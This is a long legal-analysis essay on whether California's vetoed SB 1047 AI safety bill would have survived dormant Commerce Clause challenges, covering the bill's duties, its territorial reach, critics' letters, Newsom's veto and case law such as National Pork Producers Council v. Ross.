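# Did California's SB 1047 violate the dormant Commerce Clause?

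## What did SB 1047 require, and which developers did it reach?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the Assembly passed it on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill never took effect, and no court ruled on it. Opponents had argued that it was unconstitutional because it either burdened interstate commerce or intruded on a federal matter.

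The Commerce Clause, in Article I of the US Constitution, gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from it a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. A state law can violate this limit by favoring local businesses over out-of-state ones, or by placing a burden on interstate commerce that clearly exceeds the law's local benefits.

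Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above state law. Unlike the dormant Commerce Clause, it requires an actual federal law. Congress can preempt state law by saying so expressly, by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, or by enacting a rule that conflicts with the state's.

### Duties and penalties

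Most of the bill depended on the definition of "covered model". The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses approved and sent to the governor, covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, or adjusting a trained model with additional data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

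The bill's duties were meant to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included mass casualties or at least that much damage caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition extended to other grave harms of comparable severity.

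Before training the model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol that set out its testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, send that copy to the state Attorney General, and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

More duties applied before release, or before any use beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Within 30 days after first release, the developer had to file a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer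 or someone more senior. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. From January 1, 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report.

The Attorney General would have enforced these duties through civil suits. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

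These penalties were available only where the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that simply failed to publish its protocol would ordinarily not have faced them. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, because the harm condition did not apply to injunctions. This matters for the constitutional dispute because an out-of-state company could have been ordered to change how it trained or released a model before anyone had suffered harm.

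### The missing California connection

Section 22602(i) defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", whether from scratch or through sufficiently large fine-tuning. "Person" covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. Neither definition mentioned where the developer had its offices or servers, or where its customers lived. Operators of large computing clusters had to collect identifying information from customers buying enough compute to train a covered model, and their duties had no geographic limit either. Wiener described the bill as covering developers doing business in California, but that phrase does not appear in the chapter.

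SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure did have a geographic limit. It covered systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". The limit concerned where the effects fell, so a power line in Nevada could have qualified if California depended on it. The categories for weapons and autonomous criminal conduct had no such limit, so a mass-casualty attack in Ohio would have counted as a critical harm.

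California's legislature has written a nexus, meaning a required connection with the state, into other laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 regulates a company only if it "does business in the State of California", protects only California residents, and exempts the collection or sale of personal information when every aspect of that commercial conduct takes place wholly outside California. A law on disclosing training data, passed in the same 2024 session as SB 1047, applies to generative AI systems "made publicly available to Californians for use", in the words of the Legislative Counsel's digest printed with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

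SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, also defines the developers it covers without requiring a connection to California. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it much narrower than its predecessor, and in substance it is: it centers on transparency and caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Yet it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, earned anywhere. The law also directs a state agency to review these definitions every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists criteria for the review, such as compute thresholds and ease of verification, but none concerns geography.

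### How a court would probably have read the silence

People often confuse three separate questions: whom the statute covers, whom a California court can summon, and what the Constitution allows California to regulate. Coverage is a matter of interpretation, and a statute that doesn't specify its geographic reach does not automatically apply worldwide.

California courts presume that state statutes do not apply outside California, a rule they trace to the California Supreme Court's *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916). A San Francisco company had hired Oscar Anderson in San Francisco for the 1914 salmon season, and he was injured while working in Alaska. The workers' compensation statute did not specify where an injury had to happen, and the court annulled his award. It held that a statute would reach events outside California only if the legislature clearly expressed that intention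 or a court could reasonably infer it from the act's language, "purpose, subject matter or history".

The California Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011). The plaintiffs were Oracle instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked in several states. The court held that California's overtime law protected them for full days and weeks worked in California. But they could not use California's unfair competition law to recover overtime for work in other states, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters to classify them as exempt from overtime. The court reasoned that the unlawful act was the failure to pay overtime, and the agreed facts did not show that Oracle's failure to pay occurred in California.

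Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a similar decision. In *Saberin v. Alation*, decided on July 30, 2026, a California appeals court held that two statutes on the use of arrest records did not protect a Utah employee, even though his employer was headquartered in California. The two executives who fired him were in Illinois when they made the decision.

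SB 1047 is harder to place than any of these cases, because training and releasing a model can happen in many states at once. The California Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2020). The plaintiffs were airline crew who worked mostly outside California, and the wage-statement statute did not specify its geographic scope. The court thought it unhelpful to ask only whether a claim was extraterritorial, since many transactions are partly inside the state and partly outside it. It asked instead which California connections were enough to trigger the particular statute, and looked to the statute's purpose for the answer. It also noted a converse presumption that California statutes apply to conduct anywhere within the state unless there is evidence of a narrower intent.

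On that approach, SB 1047 would almost certainly have covered a San Francisco company that rented servers in Texas, because its staff in California would have written the safety protocol, started the training run and decided whether to release the model.

If a Texas company had trained its model in Texas and sold access to Californians, the release duties would probably have applied, because the company would have been making the model available in California. It is less clear whether the pre-training duties would have applied, because a developer had to meet them before training began, when it might not yet have known where it would sell the model. The state's best argument for applying them is that the two sets of duties belonged together, since the tests a developer ran before release would have come from the protocol it wrote before training. *North Alaska Salmon* offers some support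 for reading the parts of a single scheme to have the same reach, although the court in that case used the point to narrow a statute.

The hardest case for the state is a Texas company that kept its model away from Californians. Read literally, the definition covered that company, and the legislature arguably meant it to. A biological weapon built with a model's help can kill people far from where the model was trained, so a law aimed at that danger makes little sense if it applies only within California. *SB 1047*, the June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a letter from current and former AI company employees about risks that included human extinction. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally.

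I still expect that a court would have required some connection to California. The bill's findings mentioned benefits to Californians and the state government's role, but not regulating developers elsewhere. Liberal construction also has limits. In *Ward*, the court read a worker-protection law generously but still confined it to avoid conflicts with other states. In *Sullivan*, the court added that it would not read a statute in a way that raised serious constitutional questions if the language reasonably permitted another reading. Reading SB 1047 to cover a company with no California activity would have raised such questions.

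The "in the state" wording for critical infrastructure supports two opposite readings of the provisions that lack it. The usual inference is that legislators who limit one provision but not its neighbor mean the neighbor to be broader. In *North Alaska Salmon*, however, the court took the express limits to California in other parts of the compensation act as some evidence that the silent part was local too, though it did not rely heavily on the point.

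Broad words such as "a person" would not have settled whether SB 1047 reached developers outside California either. Akin Gump's *California Federal Court Limits Reach of California Privacy Laws* describes a ruling in which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the argument that phrases like "any person" extended two California privacy statutes beyond Californians and conduct within the state. But there was express evidence that those statutes had a local purpose, and SB 1047 had nothing quite as explicit.

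### Jurisdiction and constitutional power

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant, and it is a separate question from whether SB 1047 covered that defendant. In *Bridging the Divide*, an article on the reach of state law, Florey (2014) likewise explains that a plaintiff must establish jurisdiction before the court decides whose law applies. California courts can hear any claim against a company that is at home in the state, which usually means that it is incorporated or headquartered there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. For other companies, a court needs specific jurisdiction, which requires that the company deliberately directed activity at California and that the claim arises from or relates to that activity.

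This has become easier to show for online businesses. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a data-breach suit against 3Commas, an Estonian cryptocurrency trading platform, to go ahead in California. Mealey's *Dismissal Reversed, Remanded On Jurisdiction Grounds In Crypto Data Breach Case* (2026) reports that the court found 3Commas had purposefully directed its commercial and data collection activities at California. One judge dissented, and the ruling is unpublished and not binding precedent. DLA Piper's *Ninth Circuit expands personal jurisdiction over foreign tech platforms* (2026) concludes that if a company collects billing addresses or location data that could show its users are Californians, a court may infer that it knew it had customers there. An AI developer with paying subscribers in California would have trouble denying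 that it knew, while one that posted its model for anonymous download would have a better argument.

A ruling that California had jurisdiction over a developer would not have settled whether SB 1047 covered it. The salmon company had its principal office in San Francisco, but it owed Anderson nothing under the California statute in his case.

A court reaches the constitutional question only after deciding that the statute covers the conduct in dispute. The presumption against extraterritorial application concerns what legislators intended, and in *North Alaska Salmon* the court assumed that they had the power to go further. The limits on that power come from the dormant Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause, which bars a state from controlling the rights of people outside the state when nothing connected with the dispute happens within it. SB 1047's severability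 clause covered individual applications, so a court could have blocked the bill's use against a Texas company with no California activity and still let the Attorney General enforce it against a company in San Francisco.

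## Who called the bill unconstitutional, and how did its supporters answer?

The dispute over SB 1047's reach began in mid-2024 with a letter opposing the bill from Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds early-stage startups. "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written," Y Combinator argued, so AI developers would have a "massive incentive" to leave California. This passage made an economic argument and did not mention the Constitution.

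The bill's text did not support Y Combinator's reading. A version from early June defined a developer as a person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, with a list of exclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition that month because the exclusions left loopholes. For example, a company that bought its own computing cluster might have claimed that it was not a developer. Neither version exempted companies outside California. A court might have used the presumption against extraterritorial application to limit the bill to conduct within the state, but that would probably not have exempted an out-of-state company that released its model to Californians.

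Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied on July 1 that the bill applied to "any developer doing business in California", wherever it was located. (Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a venture capital firm that Wiener said had made similar claims.) He argued that a lab could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters, and that California's data privacy laws worked the same way. A lab could avoid it only by ceasing to do business in California, which he thought unrealistic because the state was the world's fifth-largest economy and the center of the technology industry. People had also predicted an exodus after earlier California regulations, he wrote, and the industry had kept growing.

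Wiener was right that a company could not have escaped the bill just by moving its headquarters. One that moved to Austin and kept selling its model to Californians would probably still have owed at least the release duties. His comparison with privacy law was weaker, because the California Consumer Privacy Act, unlike SB 1047, expressly makes doing business in the state a condition of coverage.

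### Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional claim

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on August 2 in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. Most of the letter concerned costs to startups, vague definitions and the treatment of open-source models, but the firm also said the bill "violates the U.S. Constitution because it unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce".

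Andreessen Horowitz relied mainly on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court case behind the dormant Commerce Clause's burden test, known as Pike balancing. The firm called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous", citing compliance costs, audits, penalties and a shutdown capability that hackers might exploit. It called the benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. The firm said the test strikes down laws whose substantial burdens exceed their local benefits, but this understated what a challenger must prove, because *Pike* requires the burden to *clearly* exceed the benefits.

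The firm also argued that a state's legislative power stops at its borders and that California courts presume state statutes do not apply elsewhere. It cited *North Alaska Salmon* and a 2020 decision, *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation*, which held that California labor law did not cover a nonresident's work in other states even though she periodically worked in California. The firm pointed out that SB 1047 required no connection to California, since developers could fall under it without doing business in the state or dealing with Californians. It then told Wiener that, contrary to his letter, the bill "will not regulate the conduct of developers outside of California", and that developers could therefore avoid it by moving.

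The parts of the territorial argument are hard to reconcile. If the missing nexus meant that SB 1047 applied to developers everywhere, the bill had an extraterritoriality problem, but developers could not have escaped it by moving to Texas. Some might have escaped by moving if the presumption confined the bill to conduct in California, but then the bill would have respected the state's borders. The presumption would have helped California by narrowing a text that might otherwise have reached too far, yet Andreessen Horowitz treated it as a rule that the bill broke.

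The firm's letter asserted as fact both that the bill unconstitutionally reached beyond California and that it was easy to escape. The firm could have coherently argued these points in the alternative, as lawyers often do, by claiming that the bill reached either too far to be constitutional or too little to be useful.

The burden argument is easier to reconcile with a narrow reach, because a law can burden interstate commerce while regulating only conduct inside the state. Several leading AI companies had their headquarters in California and sold their models nationwide, so if the bill had delayed a release in San Francisco, customers in Ohio would have waited too. But if developers could avoid the bill by moving, its burden on the rest of the country would have been limited to roughly the cost of moving. Much of the damage the firm predicted, such as lost jobs and fewer startups, would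 also have fallen on California.

A narrow reach would also have reduced the bill's benefits, because a model trained in Texas, outside the bill's coverage, could still help someone attack Californians. Pike balancing compares burdens with benefits, so the firm could have conceded that the bill applied only within California and still argued that its benefits were too small to justify its burdens. That claim is weaker than the one in the letter, but it is consistent.

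After August 2, legislators amended the bill and reduced some of the burdens Andreessen Horowitz had described. The firm had complained that the fine-tuning rule applied regardless of cost, and the final bill covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The firm had also criticized a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which became a duty to take reasonable care. But the final bill had no clause limiting it to developers doing business in California. Wiener had said in July that the bill was limited to those developers, and the firm had told him in August that the text contained no such limit.

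### Would leaving California have worked?

To show that departures were plausible, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Apple and Meta had recently announced they would not offer certain AI models in the European Union because of its regulations. It cited two articles in The Verge. According to one headline, Meta would not release its multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. According to the other, Apple only "may delay" AI features there because of the EU's "big tech law", meaning the Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition and not AI safety.

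In both examples, companies withheld products from a market, which is the exception Wiener had conceded. Neither shows that a company could escape regulation by moving its offices. Apple and Meta could keep a product out of Europe and go on developing it in California. But a San Francisco lab that blocked Californian users would still have trained its model and made its safety decisions in California, so SB 1047 would almost certainly still have covered it. To have a good chance of escaping the bill, the lab would have had to both move its operations and give up its Californian customers.

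The firm's domestic examples had the opposite weakness. It listed Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities outside California, citing headlines that Apple was opening a campus in North Carolina, Hewlett Packard Enterprise was moving its headquarters to Houston, and Tesla was moving its own to Austin. These moves are evidence that companies will shift jobs out of California, but not that they will stop selling there, which a developer would have had to do to escape a law triggered by doing business in the state.

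OpenAI (2024) repeated the warning in a letter of August 21, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI predicted that the bill would cause California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" and argued that frontier AI needed federal rules, but it made no Commerce Clause claim. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, who had warned on August 7 that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Incorporating in another state would have achieved little, because nothing in the bill depended on where a company was incorporated. A developer based elsewhere might have avoided the bill's requirements by not releasing a model in California.

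According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill" and that it would not make sense for companies to leave the state because the bill applied to any company doing business there. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also described the bill as covering any company doing business in California that met its other requirements.

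Wiener's reply reasonably answered the prediction that companies would relocate, but it did not show that the bill was constitutional. It also drew attention to the bill's reach. If the bill fully covered a company in Texas with Californian customers, its pre-training duties would have governed work that the company did in Texas. Covering more of this work would have left companies with less to gain by leaving, but it would also have given a court more reason to ask whether California could regulate it. Selling to Californians would have given the state a real interest in the model, but Wiener did not explain why that interest extended to the training. He did not address the constitutional claim in his reply to OpenAI, as PYMNTS reported it, or in his later statement on the veto.

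### What other critics argued

Most of the bill's other prominent critics relied on different objections. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, came closest to Andreessen Horowitz's argument. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) warned in June that state regulation of technology "could create barriers to interstate commerce". Their deeper concern was that, because most of the leading labs were in California, its legislature could make decisions about AI for all Americans, most of whom had no vote there. They wanted Congress to override such laws, but they did not say that SB 1047 was unconstitutional.

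A few weeks later, Rozenshtein went further and rejected that conclusion. *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast published on July 5, discussed whether states should regulate AI models at all. Rozenshtein said that he did not think California was acting unconstitutionally, and that a dormant Commerce Clause violation would be "hard to establish" under current Supreme Court precedent. He later called the bill's potential impact "by definition extraterritorial", but not "in the strictly legal sense", meaning that its effects outside California might outweigh its effects inside. Rozenshtein, a law professor who opposed this kind of state regulation, had therefore publicly doubted the main constitutional argument in Andreessen Horowitz's letter a month before the firm sent it.

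Rozenshtein's policy argument overlapped with the firm's claim that California would gain almost nothing. He contrasted SB 1047 with the state's car emissions rules, which also affect the whole country but reduce smog in Los Angeles. A catastrophic biological or chemical attack, he said, has no special connection with California. David Rubenstein, a constitutional law professor at Washburn University, answered that the big technology companies were in California and that a $500 million disaster could happen there. He thought this gave the state a good enough reason to act, though he called his point political, not constitutional.

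On the same podcast, Ball said that a state regulator for AI models "challenges interstate commerce in important ways" because of how companies distribute software online. He concluded that the question belonged at the federal level, but did not say a court should strike the bill down. He also helped draft a federal bill to override state laws like SB 1047, according to From the New World's *making sb 1047 illegal*. Supporting federal legislation doesn't imply a view on whether SB 1047 was constitutional, since someone who thought it invalid might still prefer a clear statute to years of litigation.

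Trade groups concentrated on the bill's design. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter from eight organizations, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute. The letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), from a separate coalition led by the chamber, objected to the bill's liability rules, customer checks and shutdown requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

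Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the bill under the First Amendment. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that computer code is protected speech and that the bill would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before the speech takes place. The group also predicted that companies would flee the state, but it did not connect that prediction to the Commerce Clause. A court could reject the speech claim and still find an excessive burden on commerce, or the reverse.

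The legislature's early committee reports did not examine the Commerce Clause either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a 38-page analysis for an April hearing, quoted industry opponents who feared a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations", but discussed neither the clause nor the bill's geographic reach. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted another economic objection, that the bill would make AI business "too risky in California". In August 2025, after the bill had died, The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) noted that extraterritoriality had received little attention in the debate over state AI laws.

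### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 for policy reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill used training cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized systems might also be dangerous. He also said that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or used sensitive data, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Instead, it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

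None of these reasons was constitutional. Wiener's account of the veto message, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, mentioned no constitutional objection either, and he welcomed the governor's agreement that California had a role in reducing AI risks. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, provided it rested on evidence and science. He plainly thought California could regulate AI safety, but he did not address how far such an approach could reach beyond the state's borders.

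## Would the dormant Commerce Clause have struck the bill down?

A federal court probably would not have struck down SB 1047 as a whole. It would most likely have let California enforce the bill against developers in the state and, at least in part, against developers who sold to Californians. It might well have blocked enforcement against a developer with no California connection. A challenger could have argued that the bill discriminated against out-of-state business, that it regulated conduct outside California, or that it failed Pike balancing.

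### Discrimination against out-of-state business

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a US Supreme Court majority said the rule against discrimination lies at the "very core" of the doctrine. Even a neutral-looking law breaks the rule if its purpose is to protect local firms. SB 1047 imposed the same duties on a lab in San Francisco and a lab in Austin. Since most of the leading labs were in California, much of the cost would have fallen there.

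Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, suggest that state AI laws could protect large in-state companies from out-of-state challengers, because large companies can more easily afford to comply. Both write for the investor Andreessen Horowitz, and Ramaswamy signed its 2024 letter against SB 1047. Their article discusses later proposals, and its argument fits SB 1047 poorly. The bill's cost thresholds left out most small developers, and OpenAI opposed the bill, though it is one of the large California companies the bill would supposedly have protected.

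Wiener defended the bill by saying that labs would gain nothing by leaving California, and a challenger could have built a better argument on that statement. In *Brown-Forman* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that made distillers affirm that their prices in New York were no higher than elsewhere. The Court later explained that the law forced out-of-state distillers to give up cost advantages over their local rivals. A challenger could have similarly accused California of taking away Texas's advantage of lighter regulation.

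Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against SB 261, a California law that requires large companies to disclose their climate-related financial risks. Judge Otis Wright of the US District Court for the Central District of California rejected it in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (2025). The law treated in-state and out-of-state companies alike, and courts in the Ninth Circuit accept a legislature's stated purpose unless the circumstances show it could not have been a real one. SB 1047's purpose of preventing mass casualties would easily have met that standard.

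### Regulating conduct outside California

The case law on extraterritoriality once looked much worse for California. *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) concerned an Illinois law that let state officials hold up takeover bids for companies with certain ties to Illinois, even if none of the shareholders lived there. Four justices thought Illinois was unconstitutionally regulating sales between people in other states. A majority struck the law down using Pike balancing instead.

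The Court went further in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut had required out-of-state beer sellers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. The Court struck down the requirement and stated very broad principles, which Denning (2023) quotes at length in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Under these principles, a state could not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce had effects inside them. A law was invalid if its practical effect was to control conduct in other states, whatever the legislature had intended. Courts also had to ask what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

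SB 1047 would have been unconstitutional under a literal reading of the practical-effect principle. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argued in The Regulatory Review in 2025 that labs cannot train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training change the product for everyone. He was writing about laws and proposals in New York and Colorado, but his argument applies equally to SB 1047's pre-training duties.

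*Ross* greatly weakened that argument. The case concerned Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs confined too tightly to lie down or turn around, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on producers elsewhere. Two farm groups challenging the law conceded that it did not discriminate, but argued that an "almost per se" rule forbade state laws with the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read *Healy* and the other price cases as concerning discrimination, and pointed out that many, perhaps most, state laws influence behavior elsewhere.

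It is less clear what remains of the limit on extraterritorial laws. Denning, a law professor writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, concluded that the Court had dropped it from the dormant Commerce Clause entirely. Goldsmith and Volokh, who were defending a position they had taken before the decision, agreed in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that no standalone test survives.

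But Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar* rather than overruling it. In a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he described the Illinois law as one that directly controlled deals made elsewhere by people "with no connection to the State". Proposition 12, by contrast, covered only products that companies chose to sell in California.

SB 1047, at least as written, was on the wrong side of that distinction because its duties depended on training a model, not on selling one in California. The bill could instead have banned offering Californians any model that wasn't trained under a safety protocol. A Texas lab with California customers would then have faced nearly the same duties, but the law would have looked much more like Proposition 12.

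Frazier thinks the ban on extraterritorial laws also rests on other parts of the Constitution, including the Import-Export Clause and the Privileges and Immunities Clause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, raised similar possibilities in *Ross*. Neither clause would have helped an American AI company much. As Denning notes, the Court has held that the Import-Export Clause covers only foreign commerce and that the Privileges and Immunities Clause does not protect corporations. Due process would have been more useful to a developer with no connection to California.

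Lower courts have continued to block laws that directly regulate transactions in other states. A California law gave artists a 5 percent royalty when their work was resold. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down the part covering sales outside California by sellers who lived in the state. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), California officials had penalized a company for how it treated medical waste in Kentucky and Indiana, although those states allowed its methods. The Ninth Circuit held that this was probably unconstitutional, even though the waste came from California.

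Both decisions predate *Ross*, and California would have argued that *Ross* undermined them. A trial judge would probably still have followed them, because both concerned the kind of direct regulation that Gorsuch set apart. In the 2025 climate case, Judge Wright still checked whether SB 261 attempted to regulate transactions wholly outside the state, and found that it did not.

The Eighth Circuit's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025) is the main appellate ruling since *Ross* that would have helped a challenger. Minnesota had banned excessive price increases on generic drugs delivered to consumers in the state. According to the law firm Manatt's summary, *Appeals Court Enjoins Minnesota Generics Pricing Law*, the court found that the ban controlled what out-of-state manufacturers charged out-of-state wholesalers. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to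 Lower Drug Prices* describes a similar Fourth Circuit ruling against a Maryland law before *Ross*. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025) reported that the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the Minnesota case in August 2025.

Perault and Ramaswamy fairly cite the Minnesota ruling as evidence that the principle survives, but they get two details wrong. The law covered generic drugs, not insulin, and the court upheld a preliminary injunction after finding a likely violation, rather than striking the law down. The ruling would not have bound a court in California. It also concerned prices, the subject of *Healy*, and SB 1047 did not regulate prices.

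### How the justices voted on burdens and benefits

Under Pike balancing, a court upholds an evenhanded law that serves a legitimate local interest unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, Arizona ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes within the state, although the company could pack them more efficiently elsewhere.

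The pork producers also lost on this test, but the justices split over why. The official summary of *Ross* and Denning's account of the opinions give these votes:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can courts weigh economic costs against moral and health benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
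| Was the lower court right to dismiss the case? | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

Perault and Ramaswamy twice write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, did not think a court could weigh that burden against the law's moral benefits. The mistake makes Perault and Ramaswamy's own argument look weaker than it is.

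They also mistakenly write that the four partial dissenters "would have invalidated" Proposition 12, which makes the case look stronger. The four would have sent the lawsuit back to the lower court to decide whether the producers had stated a valid claim under *Pike*. No justice voted to strike down Proposition 12, and it might have survived even if the four had prevailed.

Goldsmith and Volokh treat the opinion finding no substantial burden as controlling because it was the narrowest ground for the result. Another court might hesitate, since five justices disagreed with it. That disagreement would have mattered little for a suit in California, because the Ninth Circuit had already held that higher compliance costs alone are not a significant burden. Judge Wright applied that rule to SB 261.

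### Weighing SB 1047's costs against its benefits

SB 1047's audits, reports and safety protocols would mostly have counted as compliance costs. In the climate case, which is a close comparison, the plaintiffs said that SB 261 would require significant time and money from companies and expose them to political pressure. Judge Wright held that they had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and he dismissed the claim but allowed them to amend it. He also found it too early to hear the interstate commerce challenge to SB 253, a companion law on greenhouse gas emissions, because the state had not yet written the regulations to implement it. The Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261 in November 2025 during an appeal about the First Amendment, not the Commerce Clause.

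The comparison is imperfect because SB 261 covers only companies that do business in California and requires only disclosure. SB 1047 could have stopped a developer from releasing a model, depriving customers in every state of it. Perault and Ramaswamy make this argument about New York's RAISE Act, a bill with similar duties that had passed the legislature when they wrote. It is a better argument than the one about paperwork. But SB 1047 would have blocked a release only when an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, so its burden would have been heaviest where its safety benefit was greatest.

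Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that AI developers lack the choices that pork producers had. A pork producer could meet California's standard for all its pigs, separate the pork bound for California, or stop selling there. An AI developer cannot write a safety protocol for only the Californian part of a model, and many developers offer free versions, which have no price to raise. They admit that a judge might see free access as merely a preferred way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause does not protect.

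Goldsmith and Volokh give the strongest reply, although they were writing about online speech. Internet companies routinely identify where their users are and adjust what they offer by location, so a company can withdraw from one state and stay in the rest. In *Ross*, Gorsuch counted withdrawal as a choice even though it could be expensive. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), argued that this approach favors states with large economies, because few sellers can afford to abandon them. That may be unfair to smaller states, but it would have helped California defend SB 1047.

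On the other side of the balance, California could have claimed only in-state benefits. In *Edgar*, the majority gave Illinois no credit for protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. By the same reasoning, preventing an attack in Ohio would not have counted in SB 1047's favor. Frazier criticizes state legislators for a "savior complex" when they defend AI bills as protecting the whole country, and such statements would have been awkward for California in court. But a law that protects the whole country also protects the tens of millions of people who live in California.

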